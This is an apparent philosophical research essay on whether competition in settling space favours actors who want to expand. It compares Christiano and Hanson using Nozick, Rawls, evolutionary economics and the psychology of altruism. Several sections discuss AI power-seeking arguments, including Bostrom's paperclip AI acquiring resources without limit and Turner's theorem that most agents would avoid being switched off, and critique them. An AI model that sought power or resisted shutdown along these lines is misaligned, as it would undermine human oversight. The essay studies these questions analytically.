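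### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it could use more resources to keep checking. He concludes that even this AI could go on acquiring resources without limit if it lost nothing it cared about by doing so.

That condition matters a great deal once there are rivals. Suppose that after some checking the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has made a mistake. Acquiring every galaxy could then raise its chance of success by at most one in a million, so it would refuse to take any greater risk to get them. If group A offered to leave the paperclips alone in exchange for everything else, the AI should accept, provided it trusted the offer. A community that wanted one beautiful planet for its own people might well accept a similar offer.

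Such actors want enough control to protect what they have. But they can get nearly everything they want with a tiny share of the territory, and an actor who always wants more will end up with the rest. This is an exception to Christiano's claim, because the community might reason perfectly about the future and care deeply about it. Selection may favor actors who want as many cathedrals as possible just as much as those who want as many copies as possible, but it favors both over actors who want only one cathedral.

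### Goals confined to one place or time

An actor that cares about only one place can still have reasons to expand. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use distant matter to build computers that work out how best to arrange the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Each further acquisition would help less than the last, but would also take fewer resources. Rivals would give the superintelligence a reason to build defences, but it could also bargain with them, and might be satisfied with a wide belt of empty space.

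Limits in time are more serious. An actor who cares only about the next hundred years has no use for a ship that arrives in five hundred, and Christiano's argument doesn't cover such an actor. Many actors care about the distant future, but less the further away it is. Bostrom argues that an actor who discounts the future at a constant rate wouldn't eventually stop expanding, because the present value of a far-future launch and that of the resources it would use shrink together.

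His answer leaves aside a constant factor, which depends on how long the ship takes to arrive. If a ship costs c, the journey lasts d years, the system it reaches is worth V on arrival, and the actor discounts by a rate r each year, then launching is worthwhile only if

V / (1 + r)^d > c.

The formula doesn't include the launch date, which is Bostrom's point. But suppose a new system is worth a million times the resources used to build the ship, and the actor discounts at 1% a year. It will then launch only if the journey takes less than about 1,400 years. It would settle one nearby star after another while the journeys were short enough, but it would never make a 2,000-year journey, though a neighbour with a low enough discount rate would.

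### Aversion to risk

How much an actor will risk for power depends on how satisfied it already is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* distinguishes agents who are easy to please from agents who are hard to please. Agents who are easy to please find most outcomes nearly as good as possible, so they will mainly want power to protect themselves against a few disasters. Those who are hard to please find most outcomes nearly as bad as possible and will want power to bring about the few they love.

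Suppose two actors rate outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A contented actor rates its present situation at 0.95, and a discontented one at 0.1. Each could start a war that leads to the best outcome if it wins and the worst if it loses. The contented actor should fight only if its chance of losing is below 5%, while the discontented one should fight if it is below 90%. Both would probably settle an empty star system if the danger were small.

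Even peaceful settlement may look dangerous to a cautious actor. Bostrom says that a world government unsure of its stability might refuse to develop technologies that would make rebellion easier. Long-range ships could be such a technology, since colonists many light years away would be hard to govern. Christiano also includes recklessness among the ways strategy-stealing could fail, because actors who don't care whether the world survives can use strategies that are too dangerous for others to copy. He doesn't think this matters much at present, since it seems far easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Over a long competition, though, actors who take large gambles for power will sometimes win enormously, but most who keep gambling will eventually lose everything.

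### Goals hostile to new lives

Christiano's argument applies even to a group, D, that thinks the universe would be better with fewer minds in it, perhaps because it believes most lives contain more suffering than happiness. If D stays at home and has no children, the stars will go to groups that feel differently. D cares about what happens there, so it has reason to expand without reproducing, by claiming as many systems as it can and keeping them empty, or to join with others to limit everyone's expansion.

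D's difficulties depend on what settlement requires. D can expand as fast as A if unconscious machines can do all the work, but if every ship needs a crew of a thousand people who can suffer, D has to create some of the lives it regrets. If it cares only about the total, it should accept a thousand lives to prevent a billion, although it may look for a slower method that needs only a hundred. If D instead believes that it must never create a suffering person, whatever the benefit, it can't launch the ship and loses the system to somebody else.

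According to LessWrong Wiki, two goals that do limit an AI's growth are using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. Whether the first goal limits growth depends largely on whose resources it refers to. A hermit who only wants to live simply himself will claim very little, but if he wants everyone to live simply, he has the same reason to seek power as group D and might need a large fleet to enforce his views.

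### Useful things that agents leave alone

All these cases concern what would help an actor reach its goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this doesn't show what the actor will do. He divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

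Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe depend on a still stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks the leading arguments don't establish it.

One of these arguments is a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves through a set of possible situations, each with some reward. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the situations, at least as many favour a choice that keeps many situations within reach as favour one that keeps few. A switched-off agent stays in one situation forever, so most shufflings favour avoiding being switched off.

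Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the switched-off state with a huge network of situations in which the agent can count sheep in different ways, but which it can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents should want to enter Dreamland, and we could make them harmless by telling them about it. If this seems absurd, because an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting is much the same, then the number of situations is also weak evidence about shutdown. Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about real agents by shuffling rewards. He would much rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Shuffling his values would produce a man who prefers robbing her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that man.

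*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* offers a partial defence. It treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything a second option would, and more, then an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely than not to choose the first option, though real options are seldom so easy to compare.

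Suppose there are ten possible futures. One option lets you rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets you raise the chance of any one future to a quarter, leaving each of the others with a one in twelve chance. Someone who dreads one future and likes the other nine equally should choose the first option, because under the second the dreaded future could still happen. Someone who wants one future and doesn't care about the others should choose the second, because the first would give that future only a one in nine chance. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict what someone will choose without knowing their goals.

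The paper concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for that much power and where seeking power can mean giving up a quiet private life. Settling space might fall between these cases. Perhaps no actor will ever control everything, but owning an empty star system lets an actor do more and often requires giving up little.

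Thorstad's objection also has less force when the system is empty, because there is nobody to rob. It becomes relevant when someone else has a claim, or when one actor can get ahead by taking what another has built. Then many actors may decline to do what would increase their holdings, as Thorstad declines to rob the bank. This is a bigger problem for Christiano than for Hanson. Hanson's prediction can still hold if most actors have scruples, as long as some don't and gain by it. Christiano needs actors with very different values to expand equally well, and if those with scruples fall behind, selection favors some values over others.

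## Views that judge how things are done

Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. If his reason is that he wants fewer robberies, he ought to rob one bank whenever that would stop two other people from robbing banks. But he may think that he must not rob people, in which case he will refuse no matter how many robberies he could prevent. Process-focused views contain many rules like this. A person can follow them out of concern for people in the distant future without wanting the future to contain more of anything. Group A, by contrast, wants more copies of itself, and group B wants more happy lives.

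### Rights as limits on action

Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is about to kill people and burn buildings in part of a town. A sheriff could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows is innocent. If the sheriff's goal is to minimize violations of people's rights, he should punish the man, because one violation is better than dozens. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick calls this position a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejects it. He treats rights as side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, so the sheriff may not punish the innocent man even to prevent the mob from violating more people's rights.

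Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* course notes explain that Nozick sees no dilemma for the sheriff, even though innocent people suffer whatever he chooses, because only one constraint applies. It forbids the sheriff to kill but doesn't require him to prevent killings by others. He may save the mob's victims if he can do so without violating anyone's rights, but he doesn't have to.

Nozick bases these constraints on the fact that people lead separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist suffers now and benefits later. But society is not a person, so if we sacrifice one man for others, they gain and nothing makes up for his loss. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick's discussion slides between "to some extent" and "entirely". The separateness of lives might, for example, be a reason to limit such sacrifices but not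 to rule them all out.

Philosophers call duties agent-relative when they give different people different aims. A duty to feed one's own children is agent-relative because each parent has different children to feed, whereas everyone can share the goal that fewer children go hungry. If a father could get two other fathers to feed their children by letting his own go hungry, doing so would serve the shared goal but violate his duty.

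Nozick's theory of property also depends on what people did. He thinks people are entitled to their holdings if they acquired them justly, either from nature or from someone else who was entitled to them. He adds a principle for putting past injustices right. The theory is therefore historical, and he contrasts it with theories that require a particular end state or pattern, for example that the poorest people have as much as possible. Someone with a theory of that sort would judge the ownership of star systems by how many each group has, whereas Nozick would judge it by how each group got them.

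### Procedures that make their results fair

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, compares dividing a cake, holding a criminal trial and gambling. If the man who cuts the cake must take the last piece, he will cut it equally. Equal shares would be just as fair if he had used a ruler, so the procedure is only a good way of getting them. A trial also aims at a result that we can describe without mentioning trials, the conviction of all and only the guilty, though even a well-run trial sometimes fails. Gambling has no separate standard for a fair result. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever distribution of money they end up with is fair.

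Rawls calls this last case pure procedural justice, and says it works only if someone actually carries out the procedure. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, so a thief can't justify keeping money by saying he might have won it at cards. Rawls wants the economy to work similarly, with just institutions in the background and no further standard for who should get what. He says a utilitarian has to treat institutions more like trials, as imperfect means to the greatest total satisfaction.

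If group C accepts this idea, it can't always say which of two futures is better. Given two maps showing who owns each system in the galaxy, it would also need to know how the owners got them. A could compare the two futures by counting the systems full of copies of itself.

People can support the same process for different reasons. Some longtermists suggest that humanity should reflect collectively for a long time, perhaps many centuries, before deciding what to do with the stars. If a perfectly reliable oracle offered to announce today the conclusion that people would eventually reach, someone who treats the reflection like a trial should accept, because the oracle would save centuries of work and perhaps prevent some terrible mistakes. Someone who treats it like a series of bets should refuse, because the conclusion has authority only if people reach it themselves.

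These two supporters may also disagree about when to build ships. The one who would accept the oracle's offer belongs to group B but hasn't yet worked out what a good life is. Like B, she has reason to claim systems now and decide later how to use them, since a wise conclusion will do little good if A owns everything by the time she reaches it. The other may think that claiming systems now would decide part of what the reflection is supposed to settle.

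It is often hard to tell from outside whether someone values a practice for its own sake or for its results. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, mention democratisation as one way to improve institutions' decisions and so promote long-run value. A person who supports democracy only for this reason should abandon it if a dictatorship would do better. Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, imagines a law student who thinks the law of torts exists so that victims can hold those who wronged them to account. Her teacher thinks that we teach people to believe in such wrongs because the belief has social benefits, such as making society richer. Both want the courts to stay open. A power-holder who agreed with the teacher could found many colonies of people who sincerely respected one another's rights, then stop encouraging this respect once it no longer brought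 social benefits.

### Why caring about the future need not mean expanding

Christiano argues that anyone who cares about what happens later has reason to gather resources now. This follows easily for those who want as much as possible of something. Rawls's account of what each generation owes to later ones shows in some detail how the inference can fail.

Rawls sees no moral reason to give people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. He thinks each generation must save something for those who follow, at a rate that depends on how rich it is. The purpose of this saving is to build just institutions and give everyone effective use of the basic liberties. Once these are secure, justice requires no further net saving, though people may save more for other reasons. Rawls suspects that great wealth would be a hindrance.

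He contrasts this with the classical utilitarian principle, which may demand heavy sacrifices from poor early generations for the sake of much richer later ones if population can grow and investment is very productive. B's plan at the empty star is similar, because ten rounds of colonists build ships so that later people can live in happy towns. A government that followed Rawls could refuse to impose this plan without being short-sighted, on the grounds that the benefits to people in the last round don't justify what it would have to ask of those in the earlier ones.

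Rawls reaches his savings principle by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know which generation they belonged to and had to want all earlier generations to have followed the same principle. Picchio defends this method but argues that it has the parties choosing by maximax, the rule of picking the option with the best possible result. People who reason this way might hope to be born late and want their ancestors to have saved a great deal, so the method may not support Rawls's limit on saving as firmly as he thought.

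Rawls's duty to save resembles the easily satisfied goals of the previous section in that it gives society something to aim at. Nozick, by contrast, doesn't assume that morality includes any goal we must pursue, even within the constraints. Someone with his view could show her concern for people in the year 10,000 by not poisoning their planets and not leaving bombs in their path, which she could do without owning anything.

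A person who judges only outcomes can also resist the step to expansion. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, discusses person-affecting views, which hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If nobody settles a star, the people who would have lived there never exist, so leaving it unsettled isn't worse for anyone. Gottlieb doesn't accept the strict form of these views. He thinks the stakes remain astronomical if happy new lives have even some value, because on a conservative estimate we should expect about 10^15 future people.

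A process-focused view doesn't always block the step either. Barrett and Schmidt note that the standard case for giving great weight to the far future requires only a weighty duty to do good, which other duties can sometimes outweigh, rather than full consequentialism. Group C may well accept such a duty along with its rules about fair procedure. Gottlieb allows for this combination when he says that if settling space leads to better lives, we ought to do it "after accounting for any side-constraints". We therefore can't predict what Group C will do until we know its rules.

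### Group C in four situations

If C's rules permit it to settle the empty system, C still needs to know how much of the system it may claim. John Locke thought that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars would then own that plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. He also asks why mixing what you own with what you don't isn't just a way of losing what you own. If you pour your can of tomato juice into the sea, for example, you have probably just lost the juice. He thinks that fencing off land would presumably make you the owner of only the fence and the ground under it. Likewise, putting a ring of satellites around a star might give C a claim only to the satellites.

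C's answer will affect how much it ends up owning. If A thinks that landing one probe gives it the whole system, and C thinks a probe gives it only the crater where it lands, C will own far less after the same number of launches. But C may not want even the crater, because being allowed to settle somewhere doesn't give it a reason to go. It will build ships if its members want homes, scientific knowledge or cathedrals. If they want as many cathedrals as possible, C will expand much as B does, except where its rules forbid it.

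C's rules may also limit whom it can send. Nozick imagines a couple who decide to have an extra child and kill it at age three, and who defend this by saying that the child wouldn't otherwise have existed. He replies that once the child exists it has claims, even against people who created it in order to violate those claims. By the same reasoning, C couldn't justify creating a crew of copies and working them to death by saying that they wouldn't have existed without the voyage.

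Suppose C's rules require it to expand, perhaps because it promised its neighbours to settle a system and keep a refuge there for travellers. C must then build the ships whether or not it wants the system. Once the refuge is open, C has done its duty, and building a second would not be twice as good.

Other duties apply again in every generation. For example, a church might tell each couple to raise at least four children. Its members may have no view about how many people there should be, and a couple with four children may feel no obligation to have a fifth. But the church will grow quickly if the children survive and follow the same rule. We can call this duty-driven growth, since it comes from people doing what they think they must, without aiming for any particular population size.

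This duty can conflict with the goal of the church having as many children as possible. Suppose a woman in the church learns that if she has no children, her two sisters will have eight more between them than they otherwise would. She would stay childless if she had that goal, but if she thinks she has a duty to raise four children of her own, she will have them. A duty to spread a faith is similar, though it gives people more reason to visit inhabited worlds than empty ones. Missionaries may gain a billion followers without gaining any territory, so their church could have great influence while owning very little.

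In a third situation, C's rules forbid it to take the system. Someone else may have a claim to the system and refuse to give it up. C may need the agreement of people 500 light years away and have to wait at least a thousand years for a reply. Or the planets may hold something that C thinks it should leave alone. Gottlieb mentions an argument that we have some reason not to disturb objects of scientific value, such as a world with microbes. He thinks the need to protect civilisation from extinction outweighs this reason, but C might regard it as binding.

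C then leaves the system alone, and A may well take it. C may be sorry if A does, but C has done nothing wrong. Group D, by contrast, would want to claim the system to keep it empty.

C's rules might let it settle the first stars in a region but not the last one. Nozick assumes that any adequate theory of property will include some version of Locke's proviso, which requires people who take things to leave enough and as good for others. On a strict reading, whoever takes the last star wrongs the next arrival, who finds none left. But then the person before him wronged him by leaving only a star he wasn't allowed to take, and so on back to the first settler. Nozick therefore prefers a weaker reading, on which latecomers can complain if they can no longer *use* what they once could, but not merely because there is nothing left to own. A settler can also meet the proviso by compensating them.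 Under this reading, C might own the only star in the region with fuel, but it couldn't turn away stranded travellers or charge them whatever it liked.

Finally, C may have to expand to protect the procedure. Suppose it and several neighbours have agreed to let arbitrators divide the unclaimed systems, and A is about to seize them by force. Nozick's ban on aggression allows people to defend themselves, and he suspects it lets them use force even against an innocent threat, such as a man thrown down a well on top of them. Rawls thinks people have a natural duty to uphold just institutions and help bring them about. To defend the agreement, C may need warships, fuel depots and the systems to support them, in which case it would build much of what A and B build.

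But C can't seize a neutral neighbour's system to use as a base, as B might if enough happy lives depended on it. If A's warships had innocent people strapped to their hulls, C might not know whether it was allowed to fire. Nozick raises the same problem about people strapped to the front of tanks, and doesn't solve it. C also has reason to stop growing once the arbitrators are safe, although they may never be safe while A keeps growing. By then C may have the largest fleet in the region, and the neighbours may begin to worry that C itself threatens the arbitrators. If a government were strong enough to restrain both fleets, C would no longer have to protect the arbitrators.

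These cases partly support Christiano. If we see C expanding, we can't tell whether it wants something from the stars, is keeping a promise or is protecting a court. But if C gives up a system it could easily have taken, with nothing to gain by doing so, it probably doesn't care only about how much it ends up with.

### Rewriting rules as rankings

C may seem to be just another actor with a goal, because we could rank futures so that every future where C takes a system unfairly comes below every future where it doesn't. C would then choose the outcome it ranked highest, as A and B do, and Christiano's argument would seem to apply to it after all. Philosophers call this move consequentialising, and some think any moral view can be rewritten this way.

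However, the ranking has to be a strange one, different for every actor and changing from one moment to the next. Suppose C could scare off five other thieves by stealing one system. If the ranking counts everyone's thefts, C should steal, since one theft is fewer than five, so the ranking has to count only C's own. But suppose C will be tempted to steal five systems next century unless it steals one with plenty of fuel today. Then counting only C's own thefts also favours stealing, though C's rule still forbids it. To match the rule, the ranking has to give special weight to the theft C would commit by this very choice.

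Nozick saw this possibility, noting that someone could give infinite negative weight to "my" violations of rights, so that no number of violations by others could outweigh them. He calls such devices "gimmicky" and thinks a careful definition would not count the result as a view about end states. Unlike a constraint, a goal of minimising wrongs requires people to do wrong whenever that is the easiest way to prevent more wrongs.

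Hurley's deeper objection starts from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a vicious gangster pays for his coffee, as a good person would. If only outcomes matter, the two have acted equally well, and their reasons matter only as ways of getting the coffee paid for. Hurley thinks this view confuses wanting to do something with wanting it to be the case that one does it. Someone who wants to deal fairly with her neighbour is thinking about what she owes him, and need not be trying to produce an event in which she deals fairly. Hurley argues that attempts to translate the first kind of desire into the second fail.

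If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain conditions, a mathematician can assign numbers to the possible results so that the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of those numbers. Rawls points out that the numbers "do not guide his choices". The formal result describes a pattern in the choices and does not show how the person deliberated. A mathematician who studied C for long enough might produce a ranking that fitted everything it did, even though C kept asking who had a claim to what.

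Even if C's rules can be faithfully rewritten as a ranking of futures, the ranking can't give C any reason to expand that it didn't have before, because it must favor exactly the actions the rules favored. If the rules required C to leave a system alone, the ranking must put leaving it alone at the top. Resources are useful to A and B because they open up futures that A and B rank higher. C can already reach the futures in which it commits no theft today without more resources.

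Christiano's argument thus requires that an actor's choices fit a ranking and that the actor can do better on that ranking by owning more. A ranking by the number of copies or happy lives meets the second condition, and one based on a duty to do good might, but one based on a rule against stealing usually doesn't.

An unfaithful rewriting could greatly change C's behaviour. If C tried to minimise the chance that it would ever commit a theft, it might want enormous archives of old property claims and many inspectors to watch its own officials, much as Bostrom's AI might keep recounting its 32 paperclips. Or it might disband, since a group that no longer exists can't steal. Neither policy follows from a constraint against theft. If C passed on the ranking to its successors instead of the rule, they might be very different from C.

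How much weight the constraints carry also matters. Nozick leaves open whether people may break a constraint to avert a catastrophe. Suppose C has a duty to do good and treats stealing one system as being as bad as losing a billion happy lives. It will then steal for the sake of a trillion lives, but not for a million. Barrett and Schmidt cite a conservative estimate of 10^14 expected future people, and say the estimates rise to between 10^18 and 10^45 if we give even a small probability to settling the stars or to future minds being digital. With so many lives at stake, C could act much like B if its constraints had only finite weight.

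### Which rules selection would favour

Selection can favour or eliminate a process-focused view only through what it leads people to do. A ban on taking systems without consent will often slow them down. Suppose each settled system sends out ships that settle one more in every round, so a group's holdings double each time. Suppose also that a round takes A 1,000 years but takes C 1,100, because C stops to look for other claimants. After 11,000 years A has completed eleven rounds and C ten, so A has twice as many systems. After 33,000 years it has eight times as many, if both have had room to keep doubling. A may also reach and settle some systems that C would otherwise have settled later.

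Scruples can bring advantages too. C's neighbours may trade with it on better terms and guard against it less. Nozick says you use someone as a mere means if they would have refused to deal with you had they known your intentions. An actor that secretly wanted only descendants and joined an alliance for justice would be using its allies in this way. If C's rules forbid such deceit and others can verify that it follows them, C should be a more attractive ally. Whether this makes up for its slower start depends on how much allies are worth, and in a race for empty systems they may be worth little.

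Duty-driven growth has the opposite effect. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 belong to the church that tells couples to raise four children, and everyone else has two. If all the church's children survive, marry within it and follow the rule, its membership doubles each generation. After seven generations, or about 175 years, it has 12,800 members and outnumbers the other 9,900 people. But if half the children leave in every generation, the church doesn't grow. Retention may therefore matter as much as the birth rate.

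The church's rule would give it an advantage even if no member wanted the church to be large. This is a problem for Hanson's prediction, because people who feel bound to have children could compete with people who want descendants as an end. He could answer that a fixed rule is like the urges that worked only on the home world. In a famine, four children may be more than a couple can feed, and on a rich new planet another group might raise twelve. A duty to raise as many children as one can feed would work better in both cases, and people who followed it would behave much more like Hanson's planners. But the duty would still apply to one's own children, so the woman with two sisters would still have children of her own.

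Such a duty may also make people less willing than A to wait. A can put off copying itself for ten rounds while it builds ships, because it cares about the final number. A couple who must raise four children can't leave that duty to whoever is alive in 10,000 years. The church will probably launch ships only when its home world becomes crowded, and by then A may own most of the nearby stars.

How a group enforces its duties could matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes Nozick's later view that ethics has several layers and that a society should enforce only the first, an "ethics of respect" made up of negative rights (rights against interference). A church that accepted this could tell its members to have children but couldn't force them to or stop them from leaving. A church willing to use force might grow faster, at least until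 members began to escape.

Selection would therefore be unlikely to eliminate process-focused views altogether. It would tend to favour those whose duties lead people to have children, win converts or settle new worlds, and to work against those whose prohibitions keep people at home. One group may well have both kinds of rule. A church that told its members to raise large families and never to take what belonged to others might settle many empty worlds, then lose them to a group willing to seize them, unless it was also willing to fight.

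## Whether selection shapes ultimate desires or only behaviour

Selection affects a group's beliefs and desires only through what its members do. This applies to a church's beliefs, and to a desire for copies of oneself or for happy lives. Hanson expects a plain desire for descendants to win, while Christiano expects any long-term goal to do equally well. They disagree about whether an actor's ultimate desires still affect how well it competes once it reasons well.

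### Success without the right intentions

A similar problem arose in the theory of the firm. Economists had assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics objected that owners cannot aim at this because they don't know in advance what each choice will bring. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted the criticism but thought that much of the theory could be kept. Whether a firm survives depends on whether it makes a profit, whatever its owners intended, so an economist who knows what makes firms profitable can predict what the survivors will look like.

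Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course.

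Another of his examples suggests why we may learn little by asking actors about their motives. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully tells a researcher that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour without any employer deciding to cut it. In the same way, the far future could fill up with actors who leave many descendants even if none of them wanted descendants.

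Long survival isn't good evidence of skill either. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. After the first toss, each pair keeps playing until both players have won the same number of tosses. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand years. An empire that has grown for a thousand years may likewise owe its success to luck, and we can't rule this out without knowing how many empires started.

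All this supports Christiano's claim that we can't infer an actor's values from its success. But Alchian thinks that how common a behaviour becomes depends on how likely people are to try it, as well as on how well it works. Motives therefore still matter, because they affect what people try. Travellers who pick roads at random may happen to find the petrol, but a project as complex as a starship won't get built unless people deliberately work towards it.

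He compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By crawling upwards it can reach the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to climb down or hop to another rock. A grasshopper with better eyesight could plan a route, which would be the same whether it wanted to reach the top for the food, for the view or for no further reason.

### Parents who care and parents who want to feel good

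A debate about human kindness helps make the question of when motives matter more precise. Psychological egoists believe that people ultimately want only their own well-being. On this view, a mother feeds her baby for the pleasure of seeing the baby content, or for relief from the crying. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson ask whether natural selection would be more likely to produce mothers like this or mothers who want the baby to do well for the baby's own sake.

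Sober and Wilson treat this as a design problem. A fruit fly needs humid air. It could sense humidity directly, or head for the dark, if dark places tend to be damp. A fly that heads for the dark will sometimes end up somewhere dry, but this design may still evolve if no mutation ever produced a humidity sensor or if one would use too much energy. They therefore compare designs by availability, reliability and energy use.

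For a parent, the direct design is wanting the child to do well, and the indirect one is wanting the pleasure that comes from the child's doing well. Both seem to be available to selection. A mother who seeks that pleasure already has to notice how her child is doing and want it to do well as a means, so wanting the same thing as an end would not take a completely new kind of mind. Neither desire would obviously use more energy than the other.

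The two motives differ more in reliability. The pleasure-seeking mother helps only if her child's distress upsets her and she believes that helping is the best way to feel better. If she is numb with tiredness, or if a drink would calm her faster than getting up, the baby may go hungry. A mother who wants the baby to do well gets up as long as she knows that it needs her. Sober and Wilson think that having both motives could be better still, because one may work when the other fails. According to a review in the London Review of Books, they conclude that selection should favour desires for other people's welfare that depend neither on expecting something in return nor on a "warm feeling".

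The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, finds none of Sober and Wilson's four arguments for psychological altruism convincing. According to *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, he thinks three of them fail on their own terms and the fourth looks plausible only until one considers recent findings from cognitive science.

The pleasure-seeking mother helps her child because she believes that helping will make her feel better. If this is an ordinary belief, she is unreliable, because a bad experience or a clever argument might overturn it. But minds also hold information in specialised systems that general reasoning can't easily reach. In an optical illusion, for example, one line can still look longer than another after you have measured them and found that they are equal. If the mother's mind stores the link between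 her child's welfare and her own pleasure in such a system, she may be just as dependable as the other mother.

Stich's criticism shows that we can't tell which motive is more reliable without knowing how a mind works, though it doesn't show that people are egoists. We know much less about how future minds will work than about how human ones do.

### Growth as an end and growth as a means

We can apply the same tests to actors who expand. A desire for growth as an end could probably arise, because an actor that already wants growth as a means can come to want it for its own sake, as a saver may come to love money. The energy used in reasoning hardly matters. An actor that wants growth only as a means has to remember why it is building ships, but a civilisation that can settle star systems has ample energy for that.

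Suppose a third actor simply wants as much territory as possible, like the collector of galaxies in an earlier example. It is again harder for B to expand reliably, because B needs to know everything the collector knows about acquiring territory and must also keep believing that more territory now will mean more happy lives later. If B loses confidence in this, it may stop expanding too soon.

Suppose that the collector doubles its holdings in every round of settlement, but that in each round one in a hundred of B's systems fails to send a ship because its inhabitants have come to doubt the plan. B's holdings then grow by a factor of 1.99 instead of 2, and the collector becomes twice as large as B after n rounds, where

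(2/1.99)^n = 2, so n = ln 2 / ln(2/1.99) ≈ 138.

But nobody can double their holdings 138 times by settling new stars. Eighty doublings from a single system would give about 10^24 systems, which is near the upper end of common estimates for the number of stars in the observable universe. At that point the collector would have only about one and a half times as much as B. So a small difference in reliability may not matter much in a race for empty systems, though it could still matter a lot if the two went on competing for territory that was already owned.

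Group A, which wants copies of itself, has much the same problem as B. It has to keep believing that building ships now will lead to more copies later, and some of its colonies may decide to start copying at once instead. If power depends on territory, the direct desire is for territory, and both A and B pursue it only as a means to something else. A's desire is direct only where power depends on numbers, for example in a crowded population of uploads where whoever makes the most copies takes over. The reliability argument therefore supports Hanson's prediction about who will be numerous better than it supports a prediction about who will own the most.

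It also gives little reason to expect an actor with only one desire. If two motives are more dependable than one, selection might favour a version of B that still wants happy lives but has also come to enjoy settling new worlds. This actor would keep launching ships when it doubted the plan and would still want to found happy towns at the end. This is a milder form of Carlsmith's suggestion that actors may gain by coming to want useful things for their own sake.

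Stich's criticism suggests another way for B to keep up. It could build colonists who can't doubt that expansion serves happy lives, just as we can't stop seeing one line as longer. But these colonists may be hard to distinguish from the collector. The earlier test was whether an actor would give up expansion if it could achieve its further goal anyway. B's colonists would refuse such an offer because they couldn't believe that the happy lives were possible without the territory. They might never stop expanding, even though they would value expansion only as a means.

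### Why animals want food and not descendants

Economic models help identify when Hanson's simple desire for descendants would do better than a set of inherited tastes. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, treats evolution as a principal and the animal as its agent. It makes sense to leave some decisions to the animal because it knows more about local conditions.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives the example of an animal choosing which foods to look for and where. If the best places never changed, selection could produce an animal that went to them automatically. If they change too quickly for selection to keep up, the animal does better with tastes that reflect how a balanced diet affects its offspring, and the ability to learn where each food is plentiful.

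This still doesn't explain why it has tastes for food. It could instead want offspring, try different foods and see which led to more young. Robson and Robalino answer that one lifetime provides too few offspring to learn from. Suppose option A leads to one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B has these chances reversed. An animal that tries each option once, and then commits to the one that did better or guesses if they tied, will choose A with probability

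(2/3)(2/3) + ½ × 2 × (1/3)(2/3) = 2/3.

The experimenter therefore makes the wrong choice a third of the time. An animal with an inherited taste for A always chooses correctly, because generations of its ancestors have in effect already done the experiment. After committing, the animal with the taste averages 5/3 offspring and the experimenter averages 14/9. If the two types start in equal numbers, animals with the taste will be almost twice as common as experimenters after ten generations.

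This reason for having tastes gets weaker as actors gain experience. If the experimenter could try each option a hundred times before committing, its chance of choosing the worse one would be less than one in a million. A power-holder with a million copies and good records could run such trials. It might then do very well by wanting only descendants, as Hanson expects.

A civilisation with one ultimate goal would still need intermediate ones. Robson compares an animal's tastes to the way the chess program Deep Blue evaluates a position. Chess is too complex for a program to search every line to the end of the game, so it looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. The scores might be based on how much each piece and each feature of a position contributed to winning in many earlier games. A civilisation that wanted only descendants might likewise give scores to fuel, allies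 and knowledge.

But these scores don't have to be ultimate desires. A chess program will give up its queen if it finds a forced win, whereas people often keep eating sugar after learning that it is bad for them. Future actors could have complicated intermediate goals and still drop any of them once it stopped being useful.

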